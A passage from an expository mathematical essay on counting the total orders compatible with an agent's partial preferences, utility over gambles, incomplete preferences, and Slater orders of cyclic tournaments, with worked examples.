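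So a fast way to count completions would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula. The count would show whether the formula has any solutions, which would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it.

The difficulty is entirely in the counting, since the procedure in the previous section finds a single completion quickly.

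Restricting the form of the preferences often doesn't make counting easier. Dittmer and Pak (2018), in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets*, proved that the problem stays #P-complete for partial orders of height two, in which no three options form a ranked list, as Brightwell and Winkler had conjectured. A job-seeker has such preferences if she prefers some of her offers to some of her fallbacks and has no other preferences. Dittmer and Pak also proved it for partial orders of dimension two, in which one option is preferred to another exactly when two given total orders both rank it higher. According to Chan and Pak, even determining whether the count is odd or even is hard in a similar sense in both cases.

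These results concern the hardest cases. GAP also has dimension two, but it is easy to count because it consists of two separate lists. Chan and Pak list eight families of partial orders for which fast exact methods exist. But Egas Santander and colleagues point out that families with known formulas make up a vanishingly small proportion of all partial orders. Nearly all large partial orders have three layers, with about a quarter of the options in the top layer, half in the middle and a quarter at the bottom. Chan and Pak put the typical count for these at around (*n*/2)! × (*n*/4)! × (*n*/4)!, which for 40 options is about 3 × 10³¹. An agent's preferences needn't resemble a partial order drawn at random, and may well have more structure.

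### Faster exact counting

Since a fast method is unlikely, researchers have tried to reduce the exponential running time. The recursion over initial segments takes about 2ⁿ steps, ignoring factors that grow only as a power of *n*. In 2013 Mikko Koivisto asked whether any method could do better for every partial order, and in 2026 Oka found one that takes about 1.791ⁿ steps. For 40 options, this reduces the number of steps from 1.1 trillion to about 13 billion. The omitted factors may still make the older method faster on small problems.

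Oka's method starts from a weakness of the recursion. Suppose an agent has no preferences among *n* options. Every subset is then an initial segment, so the recursion computes 2ⁿ numbers. But the options are interchangeable, so recording how many of them the ranking already contains would be enough. Most partial orders are less symmetrical. Two options may be unranked against each other but have different options above and below them.

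The method picks a set *B* of options that are all unranked against each other. The remaining options form the core. The method builds a ranking from the top, and an option in *B* becomes available once everything above it is in place. It then only has to come before the core options below it, which means before whichever of them appears first. Oka calls that core option the deadline. The method guesses the deadline of each option in *B*. Available options with the same deadline are then interchangeable, so the method only has to record how many available options with each deadline remain to be placed.

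In N, for example, let *B* contain *p* and *q*, so that the core is *r* and *s*. The deadline of *p* is *r*, the only option below *p*, and the deadline of *q* is either *r* or *s*.

- If *r* comes before *s*, both deadlines are *r*. Then *p* and *q* come first in either order, followed by *r* and *s*, which gives two completions.
- If *s* comes before *r*, the deadline of *q* is *s*. The order of *q*, *s* and *r* is then fixed, and *p* can go in any of the three places before *r*, which gives three completions.

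The total is five, as before. No completion appears twice, because each one has exactly one set of deadlines.

This is useful only if there are few enough sets of deadlines to try. Oka shows that a possible set of deadlines is determined by how many options have each deadline. To see why, suppose we number the core options by their place in a ranking that produces the deadlines. An option's deadline is the earliest core option below it, so any other deadline for that option would have a larger number. A second set with the same number of options at each deadline would have the same sum of deadline numbers, so it can't differ anywhere.

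Grouping by deadline works best when *B* is large. When even the largest possible *B* is small, the options divide into a few ranked lists, so the ordinary recursion has fewer initial segments to process. Using whichever method suits the case takes about 1.89ⁿ steps. Oka reduces this to 1.791ⁿ by choosing *B* so that the core options connected to it are at most a fifth as numerous as the options in *B*, and dividing the rest of the core into small clusters. The largest type of cluster has one option that the agent ranks against five others. At most 33 of its 64 subsets can occur in an initial segment, which gives a factor of about 1.791 per option, the sixth root of 33.

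Both the recursion and Oka's method need a great deal of memory, since they store almost as many numbers as they take steps. An older approach avoids this by cutting the ranking in two. For every initial segment that contains half the options, it multiplies the number of ways to order the segment by the number of ways to order the rest, and adds up the results. In GAP, with the cut after the second place, there are three possible segments:

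- {*a*, *b*} has 1 order, and the rest has 3.
- {*a*, *d*} has 2 orders, and the rest has 3.
- {*d*, *e*} has 1 order, and the rest has 1.

The total is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. Repeating the cut inside each half uses very little memory but takes about 4ⁿ steps. In November 2026, Kozma and Tan reduced the number of steps to about 2.829ⁿ in *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems*. They set aside the largest group of mutually unranked options, apply the cuts only to the others, and then count the ways to insert the group.

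The hard part of the insertion is a requirement that *x* come after some *y*, because the number of places for *x* then depends on options not yet in the ranking. Kozma and Tan instead count the orders with *x* anywhere and subtract those with *x* before *y*. Every remaining requirement then has the form "before *y*", and the number of available places is already known when the procedure reaches *y*. They also mention, without full details, a more complicated version that takes about 2.7693ⁿ steps.

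In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard logical formulas are to solve. The refutation involves an algorithm that counts the solutions of certain formulas in less than exponential time, but so far this hasn't helped with counting total orders. Kozma and Tan know of no way to turn a partial order on *n* options into such a formula with only slightly more than *n* variables. The obvious translation uses one variable for each pair of options, or about *n*²/2 in all, and a method that is less than exponential in *n*² can still take more than 2ⁿ steps.

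### Estimating the count by sampling

Many purposes require only a rough count of an agent's completions, enough to tell a thousand from a trillion. Random sampling can estimate the count for far more options than exact counting can handle.

The first step is to draw completions at random, with each one equally likely. One way is to start from any completion, pick two neighbouring options at random, and, if the agent hasn't ranked them, swap them with probability one half. After enough repetitions, every completion is almost equally likely, whatever the starting point. Chan and Pak report that a number of steps proportional to *n*³ log *n* is always enough, and that some partial orders need that many.

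Huber (2025), in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits*, gives an algorithm that samples exactly uniformly rather than almost uniformly. It tracks where each option could be after the coin tosses so far, given every possible starting ranking. Once only one ranking is possible, the starting ranking no longer matters, and the sample is exactly uniform. If several remain possible, the algorithm generates an earlier stretch of the process and then replays the same tosses. On average it needs at most 2.75*n*³ ln *n* operations, each of which either swaps two neighbouring options or leaves them in place. For 40 options this bound is about 650,000.

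The second step turns samples into a count. One takes an unranked pair, uses the samples to estimate which order is more common and what share of the completions have it, and adds that comparison to the partial order. One then draws new samples and repeats until every pair is ranked. Only one completion is then left, so the product of all the shares is 1/*e*(*P*).

In GAP, with exact shares instead of estimates, this could work as follows. Six of the ten completions put *a* above *d*, and three of those six put *b* above *d*. Two of those three, *abdec* and *abdce*, put *d* above *c*, and only *abdec* puts *e* above *c*. The product of the shares is 6/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/10, so there are ten completions.

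Each share estimated from samples has a small error, and these errors build up. If there are 100 shares to estimate, each at least a half, 10,000 samples for each will typically put the final count within about 10% of the true value. Greater accuracy needs more samples, but the work grows only as a power of *n* and of the accuracy required. It is therefore feasible to estimate the count within any chosen margin of error, even for partial orders where exact counting is infeasible. Peter Matthews gave the first method with this guarantee in 1991, the same year that Brightwell and Winkler proved that exact counting is #P-complete.

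## From rankings to utility functions

Suppose the job-seeker settles on *abcde*, one of the ten completions of GAP. She now has a best option on any menu of jobs. But she may have to choose between accepting job *b* and holding out for *a* at the risk of ending up with *c*, and her ranking doesn't settle that choice.

A utility function for *abcde* is any assignment of numbers to the options in which the numbers decrease from *a* to *e*. The numbers 10, 9, 3, 2, 1 will do, and so will 10, 4, 3, 2, 1. There are infinitely many such functions, because any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives another one. As long as every option is certain, they all lead to the same choice from every menu, so they represent the same preferences. Economists call such utility ordinal, since only the order of the numbers has meaning.

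This changes when the options include gambles. A gamble, or lottery, gives each outcome a probability, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. An even gamble on *a* and *c* has an expected utility of 6.5 under both functions above, while post *b* has a utility of 9 under one and 4 under the other. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes *b* in the first case and the gamble in the second, although the ranking of the jobs is the same.

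### Utility over gambles

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences over gambles amount to maximising expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, checked the theorem by computer. In slightly simplified form, the conditions are:

- Completeness and transitivity: the agent's preferences rank all gambles, possibly with ties.
- Continuity: if *p* is better than *q*, and *q* is better than *r*, then some gamble between *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and another is worse than *q*.
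- Independence: if *p* is better than *q*, then a chance of *p* is better than the same chance of *q*, whatever the agent gets otherwise.

The resulting utility function is cardinal, meaning that it is unique except for its scale and zero point. If *u* and *v* both represent the agent's preferences over gambles, then *v* = *αu* + *β* for some positive number *α* and some number *β*, just as Fahrenheit is a rescaled and shifted version of Celsius.

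For the posts *a*, *b* and *c*, we can use this freedom to set *u*(*a*) = 1 and *u*(*c*) = 0. Then *u*(*b*) = *t* can be any number between 0 and 1. The even gamble on *a* and *c* has an expected utility of one half, so an agent prefers the gamble if *t* is below one half and *b* if *t* is above one half.

More generally, *t* is the chance of *a* that makes a gamble on *a* and *c* exactly as good as *b*. Li proves that there is only one such chance. If one agent has *t* = 0.6 and another has *t* = 0.7, they disagree about a 65% chance of *a*. Changing the scale or the zero point can't remove the disagreement, because *t* is a ratio of differences:

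*t* = (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*c*)) / (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*)).

*β* cancels in the subtractions and *α* in the division. So the ranking *abc* is compatible with a continuum of goals, one for each value of *t*.

A ranking of *n* options leaves *n* − 2 numbers of this kind undetermined, so *abcde* leaves three. With two options there are none, and *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) notes that ordinal and expected-utility preferences are then the same, since the agent prefers one option, prefers the other, or is indifferent.

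### Measuring instead of counting

Every completion has infinitely many utility functions, so counting the functions can't distinguish a small gap from a large one. An alternative is to measure the volume of the set of utility functions that fit the agent's preferences. Stanley (1986), in *Two Poset Polytopes*, considers all the ways to give each of *n* options a number between 0 and 1. Each assignment is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The points that respect a partial order *P* form a region called its order polytope, whose volume is *e*(*P*)/*n*!, where *e*(*P*) is the number of completions. For GAP, the volume is 10/120 = 1/12.

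To prove this, cut the cube into pieces, one for each ranking, so that all points in a piece rank the options the same way. Points with ties lie on the boundaries between pieces, which have no volume. Relabeling the options can turn any piece into any other without changing its volume, so all *n*! pieces have volume 1/*n*!. A point respects *P* exactly when its ranking is a completion of *P*, so the order polytope consists of *e*(*P*) pieces. With two options, the cube is a square, and the diagonal cuts it into two triangles.

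If the job-seeker gives whole-number scores instead, the share approaches the same 1/12, or about 8.3%, as the scale gets finer. Suppose she scores the five jobs from 1 to 10 and may give equal scores even to jobs that she ranks. Of the 100,000 possible sets of scores, 12,100 (12.1%) contradict nothing in GAP. With scores from 1 to 100, the share is 8.7%.

Stanley found another region with the same volume by replacing each option's utility with its lead over the best option directly below it, or leaving the utility unchanged if there is nothing below. For GAP, the three new numbers for the law posts add up to at most 1, as do the two for the orchestra posts. The regions defined by these two conditions have volumes 1/6 and 1/2, and their product is again 1/12. For any partial order, the only requirements on the new numbers are that none is negative and that they add up to at most 1 along every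 ranked list. These requirements don't depend on which end of a list is the top, so two agents with opposite tastes but the same gaps have the same number of completions.

If utilities are spread evenly over the cube, the probability that a randomly chosen utility function fits GAP is 1/12. Nothing in the preferences or the theorem justifies assuming that even spread.

Some results don't depend much on the assumption. If we square all the numbers in the cube, no ranking changes, so the share that fits GAP is still 1/12. But the shares within a ranking change. Among the points that rank three jobs *abc*, half have *t* above one half, but only about 38% do if the utilities are the squares of the numbers. The proportion of agents that would take *b* over the even gamble therefore depends on the scale on which we assume utilities are evenly spread.

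The shares of the rankings can change too. In the cube, each of the ten completions has the same share. Suppose instead that the job-seeker's utilities all depend on one number *w* between 0 and 1, which measures her taste for music. The law posts *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities 3(1 − *w*), 2(1 − *w*) and 1 − *w*, and the orchestra posts *d* and *e* have utilities 2*w* and *w*. Every value of *w* strictly between 0 and 1 respects GAP. If *w* is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, *abcde* has probability 1/3, *deabc* has probability 1/4, and four of the ten completions never occur.

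So the volume gives exactly the same information as the count. Turning it into a probability requires a theory of how the agent's utilities arise.

### Preferences with gaps between gambles

An agent can rank all the sure outcomes and still lack preferences about some gambles. Suppose it ranks three outcomes *abc*. It prefers *b* to a gamble between *a* and *c* if the chance of *a* is 30% or less, and prefers the gamble if that chance is 80% or more. Between 30% and 80%, it has no preference.

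Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that completeness was a realistic assumption. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of their theory without it, in which the utility function only has to respect the preferences the agent has. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, the preferred gamble must have the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility needn't reflect a preference. In the example, *t* = 0.6 meets this requirement. It also puts *b* above the even gamble, although the agent has no preference between them. A utility function in this sense is therefore one possible completion of the agent's preferences, and it doesn't show where the gaps were. (In Aumann's 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* he reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and gave stronger conditions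 under which it holds.)

Representing the gaps as well takes a set of utility functions. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that preferences that meet the other standard conditions have a representation of this form:

*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when the expected utility of *p* is at least that of *q* for every function in the set.

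The set in the example contains all the functions with *t* from 0.3 to 0.8. They all rank *b* above a 20% chance of *a*, but they disagree about the even gamble, so the agent has no preference there. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls this reserving judgment. *Revealed Convex Preference* describes one interpretation, in which the set contains the functions that the agent considers plausible candidates for its own preferences.

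The theorem needs a continuity condition. Roughly, if *p* is at least as good as *q* at every step in a converging sequence of comparisons, this must also be true in the limit. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open about weakening this condition. A weaker condition, which concerns only mixtures of gambles, is enough when there are finitely many outcomes but not when there are infinitely many.

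GAP also has a representation of this kind. If the job-seeker's only preferences over gambles are those that follow from GAP and the standard conditions, her set of utility functions is the order polytope. Its corners are the functions that give 1 to every job in some initial segment (a set that contains everything ranked above any of its members) and 0 to the others. The counting method in the previous section used the same 12 segments. All the functions in the polytope agree on a comparison exactly when the 12 corners do. At each corner, a gamble's expected utility is the chance of getting a job in the corresponding segment.

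One can apply this test by hand. An even gamble on *a* and *d* is better than an even gamble on *b* and *e*, because it is at least as likely to land in every initial segment and more likely to land in some. But there is no preference between an even gamble on *a* and *e* and an even gamble on *b* and *d*, because the first is more likely to land in {*a*} and the second is more likely to land in {*d*}.

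Gaps in an agent's preferences over gambles also change what it means to count the compatible utility functions. If two utility functions respect all of the agent's preferences, so does any weighted average of them, because averaging can't reverse a comparison on which both agree. So an agent with preferences of this kind has either one compatible utility function, apart from scale and zero point, or infinitely many.

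### Adding a rule for choosing

An agent that has to choose between every pair of gambles could pick one function from its set, such as *t* = 0.6. It would then satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but nothing in its original preferences favours 0.6 over 0.7. It could instead adopt a rule for when the functions disagree, and some rules leave only one completion.

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) studies such a rule for gambles over amounts of money. The agent takes a sure amount over a gamble unless its original preferences rank the gamble at least as high. A cautious completion is a complete and transitive relation that keeps the original preferences, follows this rule, ranks more money above less, and ranks each gamble exactly equal to some sure amount. The paper proves that there is always exactly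 one cautious completion.

To see why, take an even gamble on $0 and $10,000. Each utility function in the agent's set implies a sure amount that is just as good as the gamble, called its certainty equivalent. Suppose these range from $3,500 to $4,500. Every function ranks the gamble at least as high as any sure amount up to $3,500, so the completion has to keep that preference. For any larger amount, at least one function ranks the money above the gamble, so under the rule the agent chooses the money. The gamble is therefore worth $3,500. By the same reasoning, every gamble is worth its lowest certainty equivalent, and these values rank all the gambles.

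The rule gives certainty special treatment, so the completion can violate independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. More than half took the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. No expected-utility maximiser with strict preferences would do this, because each option in the second choice is a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

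Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a set of two utility functions. Their cautious agent values the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,904, less than 3,000. But it values the 20% chance of 4,000 at 535 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 530. Different functions give the lowest value in different cases, so the agent has a complete ranking of gambles but doesn't maximise the expected value of any one utility function.

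A different rule would lead to a different completion. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) examines two opposite rules for prospects whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. An agent that favours certainty when in doubt judges each prospect by its worst expected value, and one that favours uncertainty judges it by its best. In the example with *t* between 0.3 and 0.8, the first agent would choose *b* over the even gamble, and the second would choose the gamble. Each rule gives a definite answer, but the original preferences don't determine which rule to adopt.

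An observer might not be able to tell that the agent had adopted a rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that an agent that cautiously completes its preferences behaves just like one that had complete preferences of the same form from the start.

### Rankings that have no utility function

Every ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, and so does every ranking of infinitely many options that can be put in an endless list. We can give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, and let the utility of each option be the total weight of everything ranked below it. If *x* is above *y*, then *y* and everything below *y* are below *x*, so *x* has the higher utility.

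This can fail for larger sets. Suppose a salary can be any real number between 0 and 1 (in millions), and each salary is available with either short or long hours. An agent always prefers the higher salary, however small the difference, and considers the hours only when the salaries are equal. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words this way, using later letters only when the earlier ones are the same. It ranks every pair of jobs and has no cycles.

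But no assignment of real numbers can represent it. If one did, the short-hours job at each salary would have a higher number than the long-hours job, with a fraction between the two. A higher salary would need a higher fraction, since both of its jobs rank above both jobs at the lower salary. So every salary would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because an endless list can contain all the fractions but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

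When gambles are allowed, three outcomes are enough to cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent compares gambles by their chance of *a*, and looks at the chance of *b* only to break ties. It ranks the outcomes *abc*, and its preferences over gambles are complete, transitive and independent. But it prefers even the smallest chance of *a*, with *c* otherwise, to getting *b* for certain. So *t* would have to be smaller than every positive probability. That leaves only *t* = 0, which would make *b* no better than *c*, although the agent ranks *b* above *c*.

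Continuity fails here. Aumann assumed a weak form of it: if every gamble that gives some chance of *x* and otherwise *y* is better than *z*, then *z* is not better than *y*. McCarthy and colleagues note that this is enough to exclude a lexicographic order on pairs of numbers. It also excludes the agent above, with *a* as *x*, *c* as *y* and *b* as *z*.

An agent can have such preferences without being confused about what it wants, because it may hold that no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents such priorities with lexicographic utilities, which give each option a list of numbers instead of a single one and compare the lists entry by entry.

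## Cyclic preferences: the rankings that reverse the fewest comparisons

Utility functions can fit GAP, but none can fit CYCLE, because utility would have to fall at every step around the cycle. The agent would first have to reverse at least one comparison. The Slater index of a tournament is the smallest number of comparisons that must be reversed to make it a total order. The total orders reachable with that many reversals are its Slater orders, and these are the tournament's coherent completions. Both are named after Patrick Slater, who proposed the index in 1961 as a measure of inconsistency in paired comparisons.

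CYCLE has a Slater index of 1. Its Slater orders are its three coherent completions, *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, each of which reverses one comparison. The standard rules out the other three rankings, but it doesn't narrow down the agent's favourite, since each option is best in one Slater order.

### Removing comparisons instead of reversing them

A feedback arc set is a set of comparisons whose removal breaks every circle. (The name comes from drawing each comparison as an arrow, or arc.) *Ordres à distance minimum d'un tournoi et graphes partiels sans circuits maximaux* (Bermond, 1972) proves that the smallest such sets are also the smallest sets whose reversal breaks every circle. This is true even though removing a comparison seems milder than reversing it, since the agent ends up with no preference instead of the opposite one. The result holds for any directed graph, meaning any list of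 comparisons, with or without gaps.

In a tournament, the smallest feedback arc sets also match the Slater orders one to one. The proof starts from the fact that the comparisons a ranking contradicts always form a feedback arc set, because the remaining comparisons all point down the ranking and can't form a cycle.

Now take a smallest feedback arc set *F*. Removing *F* leaves no circles, so some ranking keeps all the remaining comparisons and contradicts only members of *F*. It must contradict every member, or the contradicted comparisons would form a smaller feedback arc set. A tournament compares every pair, so the comparisons a ranking contradicts determine how it orders every pair, and only one ranking contradicts exactly the comparisons in *F*.

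The last step fails if there are gaps. The job-seeker who has come to prefer *c* to *a* has a cycle in her preferences among the law posts. She has three smallest feedback arc sets, each containing one comparison. But once the cycle is broken, she can fit the two orchestra posts among the law posts in ten ways, so she has 30 coherent completions.

### Counting with separate circles

If several circles have no comparison in common, a ranking must contradict a different comparison in each. The number of such circles is therefore a lower bound on the Slater index. Here is a tournament with five options in a ring, each preferred to the next two:

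In FIVE, option 1 is above 2 and 3, option 2 is above 3 and 4, option 3 is above 4 and 5, option 4 is above 5 and 1, and option 5 is above 1 and 2.

The ranking 12345 contradicts three comparisons: 4 above 1, 5 above 1 and 5 above 2. No ranking can do better, because the ten comparisons divide into three separate circles:

- 1 above 2 above 4 above 1
- 1 above 3 above 5 above 1
- 2 above 3 above 4 above 5 above 2

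So the index is 3. Bermond shows that, apart from relabelling, no other tournament on five options needs as many reversals.

To count the Slater orders, put option 1 first. This contradicts two comparisons, 4 above 1 and 5 above 1, which leaves one reversal for the other four options. Those four still contain the circles 2, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 5, and the only comparison in both is 5 above 2. Reversing it gives 12345, so exactly one Slater order has option 1 on top. The same is true of the other options, because the ring looks the same from every position. FIVE therefore has exactly five Slater orders:

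12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234.

These rankings are far apart. Moving the top option to the bottom reverses four of the ten pairs, and doing so twice reverses six, so the Kendall tau distance between any two Slater orders of FIVE is 4 or 6. No pair of options appears in the same order in all five rankings. By contrast, the completions of GAP all share the job-seeker's original preferences.

Larger examples come from stacking *k* copies of CYCLE, with every option in one copy above every option in the next. Any ranking must reverse at least one comparison in each copy, and one per copy is enough, so a Slater order reverses exactly *k* comparisons, all within copies. It must therefore keep the copies in order, and it can rank each copy in three ways, so the 3*k* options have exactly 3ᵏ Slater orders. With 30 options, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 Slater orders, but each reverses only 10 of the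 435 comparisons, and all of them rank one of the top copy's three options first.

More generally, any tournament divides into groups ranked one above another, and within each group chains of preferences lead from every option to every other. Bermond notes that the tournament's index is the sum of the groups' indices. Its number of Slater orders is the product of the groups' numbers. An agent whose preferences are cyclic within only one group therefore has the same number of Slater orders as that group.

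Nesting circles produces more Slater orders than stacking them. Replacing each option in CYCLE with a copy of CYCLE gives three groups, *A*, *B* and *C*, with three options each. Everything in *A* is above everything in *B*, everything in *B* above everything in *C*, and everything in *C* above everything in *A*. Bermond uses this tournament as an example with an index of 12, the largest possible for nine options.

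It has 243 Slater orders, compared with 27 for three stacked circles. Its 36 comparisons divide into 12 separate circles, three inside the groups and nine that take one option from each group, so a Slater order contradicts exactly one comparison in each circle. Any trio with one option from each group can be among the nine, so every such trio must appear in the order *ABC*, *BCA* or *CAB*. The only patterns that achieve this are *AAABBBCCC* and the eight made by moving its letters one at a time from the front to the back. Each group has three possible internal orders, which gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

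In 162 of these rankings, one group is split between the top and the bottom. Lampis proves that splitting is unnecessary if each option outside any group compares in the same way with all of that group's members. Any option that ranks first in a Slater order then also ranks first in one that keeps every group together.

Nesting once more gives 27 options and, by the same argument, 387,420,489 Slater orders. Nine stacked circles have only 19,683.

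### Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths

A Hamiltonian path in a tournament is a list of all the options in which the agent prefers each to the next. Every Slater order is a Hamiltonian path. If a ranking puts *y* immediately above *x* although the agent prefers *x* to *y*, swapping them gives a ranking with one fewer reversal, because no other comparison changes. The original ranking therefore wasn't a Slater order.

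A Hamiltonian path does not always reverse the fewest comparisons. FIVE has 15 Hamiltonian paths, three from each starting option. Those from option 1 are 12345, 13452 and 13524, and the last two each reverse four comparisons, one more than 12345.

A tournament thus has no more Slater orders than Hamiltonian paths. If each comparison is decided by a coin toss, a given ranking is a Hamiltonian path with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, because it has *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs. The average number of paths is therefore *n*!/2ⁿ⁻¹, and some tournament has at least that many. *On the Number of Hamiltonian Cycles in a Tournament* (Friedgut and Kahn, 2005) credits this argument to Szele. Szele also conjectured that the maximum is close to this average, meaning that the *n*th root of (maximum/*n*!) approaches one half, and Alon proved it.

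Charon and Hudry (2000), in *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments*, use the maximum number of Hamiltonian paths as an upper bound on the number of Slater orders, and get a lower bound from special tournaments. The upper bound is far above the number of Slater orders of the nested circles. With 27 options, the nested circles have about 3.9 × 10⁸ Slater orders, while the average number of Hamiltonian paths is about 1.6 × 10²⁰, and the maximum is at least as large.

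The top option in a Slater order must beat at least half of the others, since otherwise moving it to the bottom would reverse fewer comparisons. It needn't be the option with the most wins. Bermond gives an example with seven options in which one option beats five of the other six, more than any other does. Every Slater order there ranks it second, behind the one option that beats it, because that option can come first without adding reversals.

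### Fewest reversals or no needless ones

A weaker standard would allow any ranking without needless reversals. A reversal is needless if the agent could undo it, keep all its other reversals, and still have a total order.

In a tournament, the rankings that meet this standard are exactly the Hamiltonian paths, in which each option is preferred to the next. Any other ranking reverses the preference between some neighbouring pair, and the agent could undo that reversal by swapping the two. If a Hamiltonian path reverses a preference for *x* over *y*, the options from *y* down to *x* form a chain of preferences. Restoring that preference would close the chain into a circle, so the reversal isn't needless. Barthélemy and colleagues (1995) prove the corresponding fact about feedback arc sets. If a tournament's feedback arc set has no unnecessary member, reversing its comparisons breaks every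 circle, just as removing them does.

For CYCLE, and for any stack of separate three-option circles, the two standards allow the same rankings. For FIVE, the weaker standard allows 15 rankings instead of 5. If the agent discarded every comparison in FIVE that lies in a circle, it would discard all of them, so all 120 rankings would be allowed.

The difference can be much larger. *Remarks on Example 10* describes a tournament on nine options with 2,383 Hamiltonian paths, of which only 40 are Slater orders. Six of the nine options rank first in at least one of those 40. The note lists nine separate circles, so at least nine reversals are necessary. A computer search through all the paths found that the minimum is ten, so separate circles don't always give the exact index.

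The two standards can also differ when some comparisons are missing. Bermond considers an agent that prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d*, *d* to *a* and *b* to *d*, with no preference between *a* and *c*. There are two circles, and both contain *a* above *b*, so reversing that one comparison is enough. But an agent that starts by reversing *b* above *c* still has the circle *a*, *b*, *d*. If it then reverses *b* above *d*, it reaches the ranking *cdab* after two reversals. Neither is needless, because taking either back would restore a circle.

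### Does the fewest-reversals standard have a claim on an agent?

The best argument for the standard assumes that cycles result from mistakes. Suppose an agent has a true ranking, but each of its comparisons has the same, independent chance of being wrong. Szczecinski and Sukheja (2022), in *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem*, show that if the chance of error is below one half, the rankings most likely to have produced the observed comparisons are those that contradict the fewest of them. Finding these rankings does not require knowing the error rate.

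This supports each Slater order over any single non-Slater ranking, but it doesn't make the true ranking likely to be a Slater order. Szczecinski and Sukheja therefore count how many rankings contradict each number of comparisons, and they call these counts the Slater spectrum. For FIVE, 5 rankings contradict three comparisons, 30 contradict four, 50 contradict five, 30 contradict six and 5 contradict seven. With an error rate of 10%, a ranking that contradicts three comparisons is nine times as likely as one that contradicts four, but six times as many rankings contradict four.

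If all 120 rankings are equally likely beforehand, the five Slater orders together have a probability of 56% at that error rate and 31% at an error rate of 20%. A simple estimate of the error rate is the share of comparisons that a Slater order contradicts. That share is 30% here, which lowers the probability to 17%.

The argument also holds only if the errors are independent and a true ranking exists. The ornament buyer's cycle doesn't fit these assumptions well, because she would probably make the same three choices again. Condorcet's three voters fit them even less, since nobody in that example has made a mistake.

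Another argument, from caution, is that an agent that likes its current preferences should give up as few of them as possible. This has some appeal, but an agent could also reasonably ask only that it give up none needlessly, which is much easier to achieve. It can build a ranking by adding one option at a time, placing each new option just above the highest-ranked option it beats, or at the bottom if it beats none. Any option immediately above the new one is preferred to it, so the list is always a Hamiltonian path and never contains a needless reversal.

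But the result depends on the order in which the agent considers the options. With FIVE, considering them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 produces 45123, which is a Slater order. Considering them in the order 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 produces 13524, which reverses one more comparison than a Slater order does. There is therefore no reason to expect an agent that consolidates its preferences piecemeal to arrive at a Slater order, unless it goes back and searches for one.

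Changing one comparison can also replace the whole set of Slater orders. In the example with 40 Slater orders, *Remarks on Example 10* makes option 9 beat option 1 instead of losing to it. The index stays at ten, but there are now 11 Slater orders, and none of the original 40 is among them. Any of the 40 that placed 9 above 1 would now have nine contradictions, which is below the index. So all 40 placed 1 above 9, and each now has 11 contradictions.

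The example was designed to show a related problem. Suppose an agent gives first place to every option that tops some Slater order, sets those options aside, and repeats the process with the rest. Before the change, only options 3, 5 and 9 are left after the first round, and 9 ends up ranked above 3. After the change, the agent selects only 2, 7 and 8 in the first round and only 3 in the second. Option 9 now ranks below 3, although the only change was in 9's favour.

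An agent could rank options by their number of wins, as the Copeland rule does. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that this never reverses more than five times the minimum number of comparisons. But Charon and Hudry (2011) show in *Maximum Distance Between Slater Orders and Copeland Orders of Tournaments* that with an odd number of options, a Copeland ranking and a Slater order can disagree about every pair. This can happen in FIVE, where every option has two wins, so the Copeland rule allows any ranking, including a Slater order and its reverse. When an odd number *n* of options has only one Slater order, the two rankings can still disagree about (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/2 pairs, which is 21 of 36 for nine options.

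The fewest-reversals standard is most convincing when the index is small. An agent that must reverse 10 comparisons out of 435 already has something close to a ranking. But Erdős and Moon proved in 1965 that, as the number of options grows, the worst tournaments need reversals in nearly half of all pairs. Bermond gives a version of the proof. There are 2ᵐ tournaments on *m* pairs, too many to produce by reversing a small share of the comparisons in each of the *n*! total orders. A ranking chosen at random would reverse half the comparisons on average. In these worst cases, the Slater orders are still the best rankings available, but they preserve hardly more of the agent's preferences than any other ranking would.

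### How hard it is to find and count the repairs

A method much like the recursion for partial orders can count Slater orders for a moderate number of options. For each set of options, it finds the smallest number of contradictions in any ranking of that set. It tries each option *x* in last place, which adds one contradiction for every other member that *x* beats, and keeps the choices with the fewest contradictions in total. It then adds up the counts for those choices to get the number of Slater orders.

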